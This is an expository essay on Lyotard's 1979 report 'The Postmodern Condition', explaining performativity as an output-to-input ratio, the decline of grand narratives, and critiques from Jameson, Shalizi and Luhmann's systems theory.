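# Lyotard on Efficiency as the Justification of Knowledge in Computerized Societies

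## The 1979 report and the terms it uses

*The Postmodern Condition*, by Jean-François Lyotard (1979, in English 1984), is a short report on what happens to knowledge in rich societies as they come to depend on computers. Lyotard (1924–1998), a French philosopher, argued that the stories that once justified support for science and universities had stopped convincing people, and that efficiency, measured as output over input, was taking their place. He called this standard performativity and denied that it can settle what is true or just.

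Lyotard came to the subject from the revolutionary left. From 1954 to 1964 he belonged to Socialisme ou Barbarie ("Socialism or Barbarism"), a small group that attacked Stalinism and bureaucracy from a Marxist position. He then joined a splinter group, which he left in 1966. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-François Lyotard*, he had by then lost faith in Marxism as a theory of all social life.

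### A commission from Quebec and a debate in France

The Quebec government's Council of Universities requested the report through its president. Les Éditions de Minuit published it in Paris in 1979, and the University of Minnesota Press published Geoff Bennington and Brian Massumi's English translation in 1984. Lyotard calls the text "an occasional one" (p. xxv) and warns that he is a philosopher, not an expert. He adds that a report that tries both to question like a philosopher and to conclude like an expert does neither quite well.

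The English volume also contains a 1982 essay, "Answering the Question: What Is Postmodernism?", which deals mostly with art. Readers often treat the essay and the report as one work. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) presents the call to "wage a war on totality" as part of the 1979 book, but the line comes from the later essay, which was not part of the report commissioned in Quebec.

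France was already arguing about computers when Lyotard wrote. In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had asked Simon Nora, a senior finance inspector, to study how the country should computerize, and in January 1978 Nora and a younger colleague, Alain Minc, delivered *L'Informatisation de la société*. It became a bestseller, as the American sociologist Daniel Bell recounts in his introduction to the English edition, Nora and Minc's *The Computerization of Society* (1980). Their word for the growing connection between computers and telecommunications, *télématique*, came into general use in France. They worried largely about IBM, which held 60 to 70 percent of the world computer market and was moving from selling machines to running networks. They wanted the French state to respond with its own satellites, technical standards and data banks, because they thought the available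 stock of information would shape knowledge. In June 1978 the left-wing weekly Tribune Socialiste (1978) dismissed the report as one more product of technocratic thinking, written for a government that had already sold off the French computer industry.

Lyotard took a good deal from Nora and Minc. Six of his notes cite their report or its annexes, on subjects ranging from the definition of a bit to the prospects for home terminals. He concedes on page 7 that his own scenario is akin to "the computerization of society", but says he advances it in an entirely different spirit. Nora and Minc ask what the French state should do about computers, while Lyotard asks who will have the right to decide what counts as knowledge once computers hold most of it.

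### The working hypothesis

In the first two chapters, Lyotard hypothesizes that the status of knowledge changes as economies become postindustrial and cultures become postmodern. He dates the change from the end of the 1950s. Sociologists used "postindustrial" to describe an economy that runs on knowledge more than on factory labour. Lyotard focuses on a single feature of the change rather than surveying all of it. For forty years, he writes, the leading sciences and technologies had dealt with language in one form or another. His list on pages 3 and 4 includes phonology, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), computer languages, translation and data banks.

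Computers handle information in measurable quantities, so learning can pass through them only if someone translates it into such quantities. Lyotard expects people to abandon whatever can't be translated this way, and to choose new research partly by whether a computer could hold the results. Learning stored in a machine no longer has to be held in a person's mind. Lyotard calls this the exteriorization of knowledge with respect to the "knower", and contrasts it with the old German ideal of *Bildung*, which holds that nobody can acquire knowledge without also forming their mind. Knowledge that exists apart from any particular mind can be traded, and its suppliers and users come to treat it as producers and consumers treat any commodity. Suppliers make it to sell, and users buy it to make something else.

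The last step, from digitizing knowledge to selling it, is the weakest. A public library, for example, can digitize its catalogue without selling anything. Lyotard supports the step with the premise that knowledge had become the principal force of production over the previous few decades. He quotes Marx's notebooks of 1857–58 and cites American labour statistics, in which professionals and technicians rise from 7.5 percent of the workforce in 1950 to 14.2 percent in 1971. If the premise holds, firms have a reason to trade in knowledge, and computers make the trade easier. But the figures show a change in the makeup of the workforce, which is fairly weak evidence that knowledge had become the principal force of production.

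Trade in knowledge creates problems for governments, which were used to overseeing its production and distribution. On page 6 Lyotard imagines that a firm such as IBM gets permission to occupy a belt of the earth's orbit and launches satellites for communication or for housing data banks. He asks who would have access to them, and whether the state would decide which channels or data are forbidden or would be one user among others. Lyotard gives no source for the example, but he very probably got the idea from Nora and Minc's report. They devoted much of a chapter to IBM's ambitions in satellites and networks, and wrote that the company would take part in "the government of the planet". A page before his example, Lyotard cites the part of the report that contains this chapter.

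He then compares knowledge with money. The same money can pay for groceries and rent or finance a project. Likewise, "payment knowledge" circulates in the daily upkeep of a workforce, while "investment knowledge" is used to improve a project's performance. For example, a clerk who takes a course in new office software to keep a job might be said to acquire payment knowledge, and the sales data that a board consults before opening a factory might be called investment knowledge. Both may travel through the same network. A society could therefore have fully open channels of communication and still reserve some of the flows for decision makers, much as a liberal economy lets everyone use money without letting everyone direct investment. The distinction between these two uses would matter more than the old one between the learned and the ignorant.

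Lyotard writes on page 7 that readers should not grant his hypothesis any predictive value, only "strategic value in relation to the question raised". He says it need not be original, or even true. He uses it to bring out effects on knowledge and public power that would be hard to see from other perspectives. This disclaimer matters because later readers have often judged the book as prophecy, but Lyotard does not keep to it strictly. Three pages earlier, he writes "We can predict" about the abandonment of untranslatable knowledge, and just after the disclaimer he calls the scenario highly credible and gives it a good chance of coming to pass, barring a prolonged recession. The safest reading is that he believed the forecast but did not want the argument to depend on it.

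### Legitimation

The hypothesis has strategic value for the question of legitimation, which Lyotard defines on page 8 by comparing civil law with science. A civil law requires a certain category of citizens to perform a certain kind of action, and legitimation is the process that authorizes a legislator to issue that law as a norm. A scientific statement must meet certain conditions, generally internal consistency and experimental verification, before scientists will consider it. In science, legitimation is the process that authorizes somebody to prescribe those conditions.

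In both cases, legitimation concerns the right to set the rules, not whether a particular law is good or an experiment sound. A chemist who asks whether a result is reproducible is working within the rules of chemistry, while someone who asks why reproducibility should be the test, and who had the right to make it the test, is asking about legitimation.

Lyotard admits that the parallel may look forced, and there is an obvious difference, since no assembly ever voted in the experimental method. That is presumably why he puts the scientific "legislator" in quotation marks. But a point he makes only on page 43 supports the comparison. A science cannot demonstrate its own rules. They rest on agreement among experts, and they work as requests to accept certain means of proof so that argument can begin. Since a request is a mild kind of prescription, every science rests on a little legislation,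 and one can ask about its authority as one asks about the authority of a law. Lyotard thinks that the two questions have gone together since Plato and that computers tighten the link, because whoever controls the stores of information helps settle both. He combines them on page 9 as "who decides what knowledge is, and who knows what needs to be decided?"

### Language games and performativity

Lyotard borrows the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to distinguish the different things people do when they decide such questions. A language game is a kind of speech with its own rules, as chess has rules for moving each piece. Lyotard illustrates the idea on pages 9 and 10 with three sentences about a university.

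Someone who remarks in conversation, "The university is sick," is making a denotative statement, one that describes how things are. The speaker speaks as someone who knows, the listener may agree or disagree, and the statement is judged by whether what it says about the university is true.

When a dean or rector announces at the opening ceremony, "The university is open," the announcement itself opens the university. Here the listener's agreement is not needed, and a listener who replied "I doubt it" would have misunderstood the announcement. The British philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performative. They work only if the speaker has the right standing, so a passer-by who shouted the same words would not open the university.

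"Give money to the university" is a prescriptive statement. The speaker expects the listener to act, whether the sentence is an order, a recommendation or a prayer. One can ask whether the demand is just, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is true.

Two chapters of the book depend on a further game, the technical game, which Lyotard introduces on page 44. A move in this game is good when it "does better and/or expends less energy than another". A move can be a new instrument or a quicker procedure rather than a sentence, which stretches the word "language" considerably. It matters for the argument that efficiency is a separate test, since a measuring device can be cheap and fast without making anybody's demand just.

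Lyotard adds that the rules of a game do not justify themselves but rest on a contract between the players, explicit or not, and that even a tiny change to a rule produces a different game. This view is stricter than that of Wittgenstein, who thought that no definition could capture what games have in common. Lyotard partly acknowledges the difference in note 33, where he quotes the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who define a game as the totality of its rules, and remarks that this definition is foreign to Wittgenstein's spirit. Lyotard's case against efficiency as a universal standard depends on fairly clear boundaries between games, so a reader who prefers Wittgenstein's looser account has reason to resist it early on.

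Performativity belongs to the technical game. Lyotard introduces the word on page 11, in an account of German systems theory (the view of society as a self-regulating system, which he disputes at length later), as "the optimization of the global relationship between input and output". On page 46 the English text has "the best possible input/output equation", which is a little misleading. The French in Lyotard's *La condition postmoderne* is *le meilleur rapport input/output*, and *rapport* is the ordinary word for a ratio:

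performativity = output ÷ input

In a laboratory, the output might be the information an instrument yields, and the input the energy or money it uses. To legitimate something by performativity is to justify it on the grounds that it raises the ratio of output to input for the whole system.

"Performativity" looks like the noun that goes with Austin's "performative", and many readers have taken it for that. Lyotard anticipated this confusion in note 30, on page 88, where he separates Austin's precise term from performativity "in the new current sense of efficiency measured according to an input/output ratio". But he then blurs the distinction by adding that the two meanings "are not far apart", since Austin's performative achieves the optimal performance. He seems to mean that when the dean declares the university open, a single sentence produces its whole effect at once and nothing is wasted.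 The comparison works for a limiting case, but the two ideas are still different. Efficiency comes in degrees, and a better machine can increase it, whereas the dean's declaration works because of the dean's office. A passer-by without that office could not open the university with the same words, whatever machine they used.

The confusion starts in the foreword to the English edition, where the American critic Fredric Jameson credits Lyotard with promoting the "performative" to the basic principle of contemporary science. Jameson explains this as the view that scientific work is justified by generating new statements. That view has little to do with efficiency and is closer to what Lyotard, in the last chapter, calls paralogy, a move that unsettles the accepted rules of a field. Munday (2018), in *Performativity and Education*, credits Lyotard with coining the word, but the phrase "new current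 sense" suggests that Lyotard thought he was adopting an existing usage.

### The two grand narratives

Before efficiency, the authority to set the rules of knowledge came from grand narratives, or metanarratives. These are stories about the whole of history that explain why knowledge is worth pursuing and why institutions deserve obedience. The introduction to *The Postmodern Condition* mentions several, including the creation of wealth, but chapter 9 examines only two in detail.

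The narrative of emancipation has humanity as its hero. In this narrative, all peoples have a right to science, but priests and tyrants have kept it from them, and by winning it back they learn to govern themselves. Lyotard's main example is primary schooling under the French Third Republic (1870–1940). He reads even Napoleon's colleges for officials this way, as the state's effort to train administrators who would spread new knowledge and so help the nation become free. Knowledge serves citizens by showing them what is possible, while they decide what is just. A scientist who thinks the state no longer represents the people may therefore refuse to work for it and use scientific expertise to show that the people are not free.

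The speculative narrative is German and centers on the university. Its main example is the University of Berlin, founded between 1807 and 1810. Wilhelm von Humboldt had to choose between plans for it by the philosophers Johann Gottlieb Fichte and Friedrich Schleiermacher, and he preferred Schleiermacher's, which was more liberal. Humboldt held that science should follow its own rules with no outside purpose, but also that the university should use it for the moral training of the nation. These aims conflict, because a true description of the world does not establish how anyone should live. Humboldt tried to reconcile them by positing a single Spirit that seeks to derive everything from one principle, relate everything to one ideal, and unite the principle and the ideal in one Idea. If there is such a Spirit, the search for truth and the pursuit of justice coincide. In his *Encyclopedia* (1817–27),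 Hegel tried to carry out this project by giving each science its place in the story of Spirit coming to know itself. In this narrative, knowledge has the authority to define the state and society, is subordinate to no one, and is not justified by its usefulness.

Lyotard thinks Marxism wavered between the two stories. Under Stalin the Party took the university's place, and the sciences figured only as quotations in the story of the march to socialism. Critical Marxism kept to the story of emancipation and valued the sciences for helping workers free themselves. On page 13 he names Socialisme ou Barbarie among the few groups that had kept critical Marxism alive. In a note he lists himself, without comment, among the editors of its journal, though by 1979 he no longer believed the story of emancipation either.

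## How efficiency took the place of the grand narratives

"Simplifying to the extreme," Lyotard defines the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives" (p. xxiv). In chapter 10 he tries to explain where this incredulity came from. He calls the change delegitimation, meaning that the story of emancipation and the story of Spirit both lost credibility.

### How the stories eroded

Lyotard attributes the crisis of the grand narratives mainly to "an internal erosion of the legitimacy principle of knowledge" (p. 39), which began in the nineteenth century, well before computers. He also mentions two causes from after the Second World War (pp. 37–38). New technologies shifted attention from the ends of action to its means, and capitalism recovered, pushed the communist alternative aside and encouraged people to value private consumption. But he warns that anyone who searches for causes in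 this way is bound to be disappointed, because they would still have to show how technology or prosperity made people stop believing a story about history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Postmodernism* nevertheless gives technology as part of his explanation. Lyotard later added a historical cause. *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience* (Simons, 2022) quotes *The Differend* (1983), where he argues that Auschwitz refutes the speculative doctrine that everything real is rational.

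The speculative story ranks the ordinary sciences rather low. A chemist's finding becomes real knowledge only when philosophy gives it a place in the development of Spirit. On page 38 Lyotard applies this rule to itself. The rule counts as knowledge only if it too has a place in that development, which requires that Spirit exists and develops. A Hegelian can simply assume this. Someone who asks for proof, as a scientist would, gets none, and may conclude that the assumption is just a rule people accept to play the speculative game. Lyotard finds the same move in Nietzsche, who traced European nihilism to people turning science's demand for truth on science itself.

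This argument shows that the story is circular, but not that it is false. As Lyotard says a few pages later, the sciences can't demonstrate their own rules either. But the speculative philosophers, unlike the sciences, promised a foundation for all knowledge. Without the philosophers' system, no discipline has a fixed place. Fields overlap, faculties split into institutes, and universities settle for passing on established knowledge, so they produce teachers more than researchers.

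The emancipation story has a different weakness, which is that a prescription does not follow logically from a description alone. Lyotard illustrates this on page 40 with a door. "The door is closed" describes a situation, while "Open the door" tells somebody to change it. Getting from the first to the second requires a further premise, for instance that people are waiting outside and ought to be let in, and that premise is itself partly a prescription. Similarly, a survey might establish that a third of a country's children cannot read, but it follows that the state should build schools only if one adds that children ought to learn to read, which almost everyone accepts but the survey does not establish.

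The closed-door example threatens the more hopeful version of the story, in which the spread of science will by itself make a people just and free. True descriptions could accumulate forever without producing a just command. The example does not threaten the version in which citizens, not scientists, decide what is just (p. 36).

Lyotard concludes that science plays its own game and can justify neither the other games nor itself. He isn't gloomy about this. He says that the writers and philosophers of turn-of-the-century Vienna did the mourning, and that by now "most people have lost the nostalgia for the lost narrative" (p. 41). He offers no evidence for that last claim, which matters for an objection discussed below.

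### From proof to money

Simons argues that most of the book concerns what replaced the grand narratives, although readers remember it for what it says about their end. Chapter 11 approaches this replacement through argument and evidence, the two things a researcher needs to get a claim accepted.

In discussing argument, Lyotard appeals to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that arithmetic contains propositions its axioms can neither prove nor refute. Lyotard generalizes this to the claim that all formal systems have internal limitations (p. 43). That is too strong, because propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", satisfies all four of the conditions he lists on page 42: it is consistent, complete and decidable, and its axioms can be independent of one another. Lyotard concludes that scientists argue in many different formal languages, and that they make progress either by making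 a new argument within the rules or by inventing new rules. He doesn't really need Gödel for this conclusion, since one could learn the same thing from the history of geometry.

Lyotard links money to truth through the need for evidence. To prove a claim about the world, researchers need observations. Human senses are unreliable and limited in range, so researchers use instruments, which belong to the technical game, where efficiency is the test, and which cost money. Lyotard notes that Descartes was already asking for laboratory funds at the end of the *Discourse on Method*. "No money, no proof," he writes on page 45, and so "no verification of statements and no truth". Science becomes a game for the rich, in which "whoever is wealthiest has the best chance of being right". This is what he means by an equation between wealth, efficiency and truth.

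Lyotard moves too quickly from "no verification" to "no truth." A distant planet has a certain mass whether or not anyone can afford the telescope to measure it. Money affects which claims people can check and who checks them first, but a rich laboratory can still get a disappointing result. His equation of wealth with truth holds if being "right" means being able to prove one's case to other scientists, which is probably how he intends it. This is still serious, because claims nobody pays to test stay out of the debate.

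Wealth pays for scientific proof, and during the first industrial revolution, at the end of the eighteenth century, people discovered that technology also produces wealth. In Lyotard's account, a manufacturer invests in a machine that does a task more efficiently. The improvement yields a surplus, which the manufacturer realizes by selling the product. Part of the revenue then funds research to improve performance further, which starts the cycle again. Lyotard says that science becomes a force of production at this point.

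The meaning of "output" shifts from the information an astronomer gets from an instrument to something a manufacturer can sell. An instrument can have an excellent ratio of output to input in the first sense and a terrible one in the second, and Lyotard's argument about truth depends on investors increasingly applying the second. He doesn't say exactly when or how this change happened, though he describes company habits such as market research and the calculation of individual returns spreading into applied laboratories.

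Simons thinks the common reading of performativity as just another name for capitalism is misleading, because Lyotard's later works treat capitalism as the latest form of a much older process that began before human beings existed. This view fits the 1979 text less well. On page 45, Lyotard writes that the desire for wealth, more than the desire for knowledge, first imposed the demand for better performance on technology, and that technology had joined with profit before it joined with science.

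Lyotard concedes that "Even today, progress in knowledge is not totally subordinated to technological investment." A note gives the example of researchers who used amateur radio equipment to test some implications of relativity. He also notes that companies and states fund basic research at a loss, sometimes for years, because they think this makes a decisive and profitable discovery more likely. Performativity still justifies this funding, over a longer period, but researchers have considerable freedom in the meantime. He adds that centers for "pure" research suffer less from company methods and get less money.

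### How power comes to justify itself

Lyotard argues on pages 46 and 47 that power can give people the authority to say what is true or just, even though force seems to belong only to the technical game. What he calls "reality" supplies the evidence for scientific claims in the game of truth, and in the game of justice it is where people carry out laws and promises, or fail to. Whoever has the technology to control reality will therefore win more arguments and see more of their orders obeyed.

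Suppose a city installs speed cameras on every road. It can now prove more reliably in court which drivers broke the limit. It can also fine nearly all of them, so drivers come to treat the limit as a settled rule. Officials cite the cameras' accident data when they ask for more cameras. The city's technical power has made it better at proving its claims and enforcing its decisions, and both successes then count as reasons to give it more power.

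Power justifies science and law by their efficiency, and justifies that efficiency by appeal to science and law. Lyotard calls this circle self-legitimating. He calls the general method context control, which means improving one's own performance by mastering the people or things in one's surroundings. His account of law draws on the German systems theorist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that efficient procedures were replacing the normative force of laws. Computers strengthen the circle because a statement or order becomes more effective as its author gathers more information about what it concerns.

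Lyotard says only that context control "can pass for a kind of legitimation", and he calls the result "de facto". In the city with the cameras, a perfectly enforced speed limit could still be unfair, and nobody has yet asked whether it is. The circle explains why people might stop asking that question, but it doesn't show that the limit is fair.

### Two projects and one ratio

An invented example shows the effect on research. A funder has one million dollars and must choose between two projects that each cost that much. Project A would develop a medical sensor that the funder expects to bring in three million dollars in licence fees. Project B would repeat a published experiment to find out whether its result is true, but nobody would pay for the answer.

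- Project A: 3 million ÷ 1 million = 3
- Project B: 0 ÷ 1 million = 0

Project A easily ranks first. But this example is slightly one-sided, because the ratio can sometimes favour a check. Suppose the funder is about to spend ten million dollars on a factory that will be worthless if the published result is false, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is false. A conclusive check would save an expected four million dollars (0.4 × 10 million). Project B now scores 4 and ranks first.

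The published result is equally likely to be true in both cases, but the two differ in how much would be lost if it were wrong. If nobody plans to build anything on the result, B scores 0 whatever the experiment shows, so truth itself has no effect on the score. The ratio also can't establish its own inputs. Someone has to find out whether the forecast of three million dollars is accurate, which is a question of fact. Nor does the ratio settle whether a funder should aim for licence fees, or who should be able to afford the sensor.

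The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lyotard adds a practical problem, which is that many discoveries prove useful only much later. Funders who want a safe investment tend to back whatever most experts already expect to pay off, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage from the start.

In a note on page 97, Lyotard gives a British example as evidence that governments had begun to think this way. By 1970 the University Grants Committee, which divided state money among the universities, had been "persuaded to take a much more positive role in productivity". In the same note he suggests that if nobody can calculate the chances of innovation, the public interest may lie in supporting all research, without testing its efficiency after a fixed period. This suggestion seems to have attracted little attention. It challenges performativity on something close to its own terms,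 since it implies that funders who want results shouldn't try too hard to predict them.

### Teaching for use

Chapter 12 applies the same standard to education. A university that serves society's performance has to supply society with skills. Some of these skills are for competing on the world market, above all in computing and telecommunications. Others keep society running, and planners measure them by the number of doctors, teachers, engineers and administrators. Under the emancipation story, universities also spread a model of how to live and trained an elite to lead the nation to freedom. Lyotard writes that they must now "create skills, and no longer ideals" (p. 48).

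The student body changes accordingly. Besides young people training for the professions and new technical jobs, Lyotard describes a large group in the arts and human sciences who are in effect unemployed, though the statistics don't count them as job seekers. He also expects universities to teach adults "à la carte" throughout their working lives, partly for promotion and retraining. He thinks this teaching can also help people make sense of their own experience, and says he saw it do so in many departments at Vincennes, the experimental university in Paris where he taught.

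Teachers lose authority over the institution. Almost everywhere, others set its budget and teachers only distribute what they are assigned. Lyotard cites French figures to show how little governments now favoured the cheap, open university of the emancipation story. The higher education budget rose from 3,075 million francs in 1968 to 5,454 million in 1975, but fell from about 0.55 to 0.39 percent of national product. These figures show that higher education became a lower priority, but not that officials had judged it inefficient, since a government short of money might have made the same cuts for other reasons.

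Computers could take over much of the teaching. Students would consult libraries and data banks at terminals, and would have to learn which memory bank to use and how to phrase questions to avoid misunderstandings. Lyotard doesn't think teaching would necessarily suffer. He says that partly replacing teachers with machines is intolerable only to people who still see education as part of the life of Spirit or the emancipation of humanity. Students, governments and universities have mostly stopped asking "Is it true?" and now ask "What use is it?" (p. 51). Where knowledge is for sale, this usually means "Is it saleable?", and where the aim is power, "Is it efficient?"

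A good memory for data gives little advantage once everyone has the same data banks. Lyotard imagines research becoming, for experts, what game theory calls a game of perfect information, in which nothing relevant is hidden from any player. The advantage then goes to whoever connects facts that others had kept apart, an ability he calls imagination. Imagination therefore increases performativity, and universities encourage interdisciplinary work and teams in order to get more of it. Lyotard is rather sceptical about the teams. They work well within an existing model, but it is less clear that they are good at thinking up new ones. When they do, it is hard to separate the effect of the team from the talent of its members.

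Lyotard expects institutions to divide the work, with simplified mass teaching for professional skills and small, privileged groups for imaginative minds. He concludes on page 53 that both developments are "sounding the knell of the age of the Professor". He argues that a professor is no better than a network of data banks at transmitting established knowledge, and no better than an interdisciplinary team at inventing new moves. But someone who can do both jobs might still be worth having, particularly as he thinks students need training in how to connect fields, and professors presumably make up many of the teams' members. His argument supports only the narrower conclusion that professors are losing their special authority.

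### Have the stories really gone?

In his foreword, Fredric Jameson doubts that the great narratives have disappeared. He suggests on page xii that they have gone underground and still shape how people think and act without their being aware of it. He finds one in Lyotard's own book, which he thinks transfers modernist artists' old faith in endless innovation to science.

The text offers Jameson considerable support. On page 28 Lyotard says that the older solutions to the problem of legitimation are "not obsolete in principle, but only in their expression", and that nobody should be surprised to find them surviving in other forms. He says that scientists interviewed on television about a discovery tell an epic of knowledge, and that the state spends heavily to help them because it needs public consent. On page 35 he writes that the emancipation story is "gaining new vigor". These passages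 are hard to reconcile with his claim on page 37 that the grand narrative has lost its credibility in every form. They also suggest that Jameson may concede too much in treating the surviving narratives as unconscious, since the scientists tell theirs openly.

Lyotard could best reply by separating what moves people from what justifies their institutions. A story that influences people unconsciously might explain why taxpayers put up with the cost of a telescope, but nobody could offer it to them as a reason while it stayed unconscious. He can accept much of what Jameson says about motives and still hold that the stories no longer justify anything. He would have to give up the claim that most people have lost their nostalgia for the grand narratives, or find evidence for it.

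Horne (1988), in *Jameson's Strategies of Containment*, defends Lyotard more aggressively. He argues that Jameson moves the narratives into the unconscious to avoid asking whether anyone can know them to be true, and then hopes that the history of class struggle will supply an "is" from which to derive an "ought". This is a fair complaint about Jameson's politics, because Jameson says on page xix that the great narratives legitimate the actions of militants. But it doesn't undermine his psychological claim, because a story can influence people without justifying anything.

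Jameson also asks how one can do without narrative by means of a narrative, which raises the suspicion that the decline of the grand narratives is itself a grand narrative. Lyotard admits on page 28 that he is telling a story about knowledge in the West. His later answer, as Simons describes it, is a fable about the universe with energy as its protagonist and no promise of emancipation. A simpler answer for the 1979 book is that an account of how the grand narratives declined, however sweeping, gives nobody a reason to pursue knowledge or obey an institution.

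### Shalizi's charge of equivocation

In a review on his website, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021) argues that the book is much less radical than its admirers and enemies supposed. He points out that the grand narratives concern why science is worth pursuing, so its results would be just as reliable if the narratives were myths. He thinks delegitimation is mostly the familiar gap between "is" and "ought", which Max Weber, Bertrand Russell, Karl Popper and most defenders of science accepted.

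Shalizi is right about the closed door. Lyotard hardly hides the debt, since he mentions Kant in the same passage. The argument against the speculative story is different, however, because it depends on whether a theory of knowledge can pass its own test. Lyotard also goes further than Weber in *Just Gaming*, a book of conversations from the same year. There, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he radicalizes Hume's point by holding that "we judge without criteria", with no theoretical foundation for claims about justice. A reader of *The Postmodern Condition* alone could still reasonably side with Shalizi.

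Shalizi also accuses Lyotard of equivocation. On page 41 Lyotard says people know that legitimation can come only from "their own linguistic practice and communicational interaction", but a few pages later he says that efficiency has been legitimating knowledge since the industrial revolution.

Lyotard does at least know that what justifies a rule differs from what merely passes as a justification. On page 41 he praises Wittgenstein for outlining "a kind of legitimation not based on performativity", and on page 46 he attributes the pursuit of power to the people who finance research. So the most likely reading is that funders and officials treat efficiency as a justification, while the rules of a science get their authority from the scientists who agree to them. His concession on page 45 that investment doesn't wholly govern knowledge fits this reading, because it allows the two to exist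 side by side. But Lyotard causes some of the confusion himself by using one word for both, and he never explains how the "most people" of page 41, who know better, are related to the students of page 51 who ask what use knowledge is.

Shalizi also wonders whether Lyotard would regard "science makes technological power possible" as a legitimating narrative. The introduction suggests that he might, since it lists "the creation of wealth" among the grand narratives (p. xxiii). In that case one grand narrative would have displaced the others, rather than efficiency replacing them all. Lyotard could reply that the story of wealth ends with progress enriching everybody, whereas a ratio of output to input has no ending and doesn't specify who gets the output. That difference is real but can be hard to see in practice. A minister who defends a research budget by promising growth may be calculating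 a return or telling the story of prosperity for all, and is quite possibly doing both.

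## The dispute over efficiency, truth and justice

Systems theory, which describes society as self-regulating, could support efficiency as the final standard. Lyotard attacks this picture of society in chapters 4 and 14 of *The Postmodern Condition*, and in chapter 13 he tries to show that modern science has undermined the theory.

### Parsons and Luhmann

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) held that explaining anything in a society meant relating it to the state of the whole. In a passage Lyotard quotes on page 12, Parsons writes that a process either helps maintain or develop the system or is "dysfunctional", meaning it makes the system less integrated or less effective. For example, a school that supplies trained workers would be functional, and a long strike would be dysfunctional. Lyotard calls this version optimistic. It suited growing economies with a moderate welfare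 state and assumed that the system would more or less meet people's needs.

Lyotard finds the later German version of systems theory "technocratic, even cynical" (p. 11). As he describes it, the system's true goal is performativity, and people's needs and hopes are secondary. Strikes, crises and even revolutions only make the system readjust and become more viable, and the only alternative is decline. If even a revolution counts as a readjustment, it is hard to see what event could count against the theory.

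Lyotard mainly has in mind the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who had studied law and worked as a civil servant. He attributes to Luhmann the view that a system must reduce complexity. If every message could reach everybody, officials would have too much to consider and would decide too late (p. 61). Lyotard had already used Luhmann's supposed view that procedures were replacing the normative force of laws (p. 46). He now adds that administrators could guide people's aspirations, through a "quasi-apprenticeship", until these fitted the decisions (p. 62). A planning office that worked this way would choose a motorway's route without asking residents, then hold hearings to bring them round to it.

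### How fair the portrait was

The claim about complexity is Luhmann's own. *The myth of the system* (Rossbach, 2000) dates it to the later 1960s, when Luhmann made complexity the reference point of his whole theory. The world offers more possibilities than any system can handle, so a system has to select. But Luhmann came to this position by disagreeing with Parsons. He thought Parsons's method was circular because it explained whatever happened in a structure by the need to preserve that structure. Luhmann treated a function as a problem with several possible solutions, which the sociologist compares. For example, a court, a mediator and a feud might all deal with the same quarrel. This method does not imply that a society has a single goal, or that the goal is a ratio.

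Lyotard takes the claim about procedures from Luhmann's *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through Procedure", 1969) but changes it somewhat. Luhmann defines legitimacy there as a general readiness to accept decisions whose content is still open, within certain limits of tolerance. Someone who goes to court takes on a role and argues a case in public, and after losing will find few allies for a protest. The loser doesn't have to think the verdict is right. Lyotard is right that Luhmann shifts the emphasis from what a law says to how officials reach decisions, which is an unsettling view of justice. But Luhmann was writing about acceptance, while "performativity", the ratio of output to input, is Lyotard's term. Lyotard cites Luhmann's book for the claim without giving a page, and in the next note quotes the sociologist Claus Mueller, who comments that a technocratic kind of legitimation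 gives no weight to citizens' beliefs or to morality. Lyotard may have read Luhmann partly through Mueller.

Lyotard distorts Luhmann's claim about aspirations more than any other. In note 215 he quotes page 35 of Luhmann's book, which describes legitimation as a learning process with "a minimum of friction", but in his own text this becomes learning "free of all disturbance". He adds that procedures should make individuals "want" what the system needs, though Luhmann's theory only required people to put up with decisions. For this addition he cites David Riesman, William H. Whyte and Herbert Marcuse, who wrote about conformity in America.

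Others had been suspicious before Lyotard. In a joint volume of 1971, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and Luhmann debated whether systems theory is a theory of society or "social technology", a technique for managing people. Rossbach cites Luhmann's reply for the view that the world contains no ready-made valid norms, only the problem of what is valid. That position is respectable, but it leaves open who should settle the problem, which Habermas and Lyotard both wanted to know.

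Luhmann's later theory fits the input/output picture much worse. In *Social Systems*, first published in German in 1984, Luhmann (1995) announces a "Paradigm Change in Systems Theory" and describes social systems as producing their own elements. Law sorts communications into legal and illegal, and science sorts them into true and false. Each system depends on its surroundings, but it doesn't take in finished elements from outside as a factory takes in parts. A payment can therefore fund an experiment without making the result true, which is close to Lyotard's own view of language games. Lyotard could not have read this book in 1979, so the mismatch isn't evidence that he was careless, but readers who know Luhmann only from *The Postmodern Condition* will misunderstand Luhmann's theory.

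In March 1995 Luhmann lectured on postmodernism at the London School of Economics. In *Teoría de sistemas y posmodernismo*, the Spanish edition of the lecture, he finds Lyotard's point about the end of metanarratives interesting and agrees that no generally accepted symbol of society's unity remains. He sees no new era in this, because the economy, schools and politics did not all change at the same time. He has also stopped expecting specialized systems to support one another, so the society he describes is far from one that programs itself like a computer. Physicists made the atomic bomb possible and left politicians with a problem that physics cannot solve. When lawmakers ask what will happen if they change one factor in the stratosphere, scientists increasingly answer that the matter is too complex to forecast.

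### What a ratio cannot decide

Lyotard's criticism still applies, because governments and firms can pursue efficiency without drawing on sociology. In *Capitalism, Modernism and Postmodernism*, Eagleton accepts that the "performativity principle" describes what really counts in late capitalism.

Lyotard's basic argument is the one from language games, and on page 63 he describes what happens to justice when people replace it with efficiency, the test of the technical game. Under the criterion of power, hardship gives nobody a right to anything. Relief is warranted only if it improves the system's performance or if withholding it might destabilize the system. Suppose two equally poor towns ask for help with heating, the budget covers one, and only one of them can block a main road. Under this criterion, the town that can block the road gets the help. That may be prudent, but its residents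 don't deserve heating more than the other town's residents do.

A defender of efficiency could answer that officials should count each heated home as output, which would give a more humane result. But, as with the funder's two projects, officials can't use the ratio to decide what to count, or how many delayed lorries matter as much as one pensioner in a cold home. So the argument gives efficiency a large role in choosing means, but not ends.

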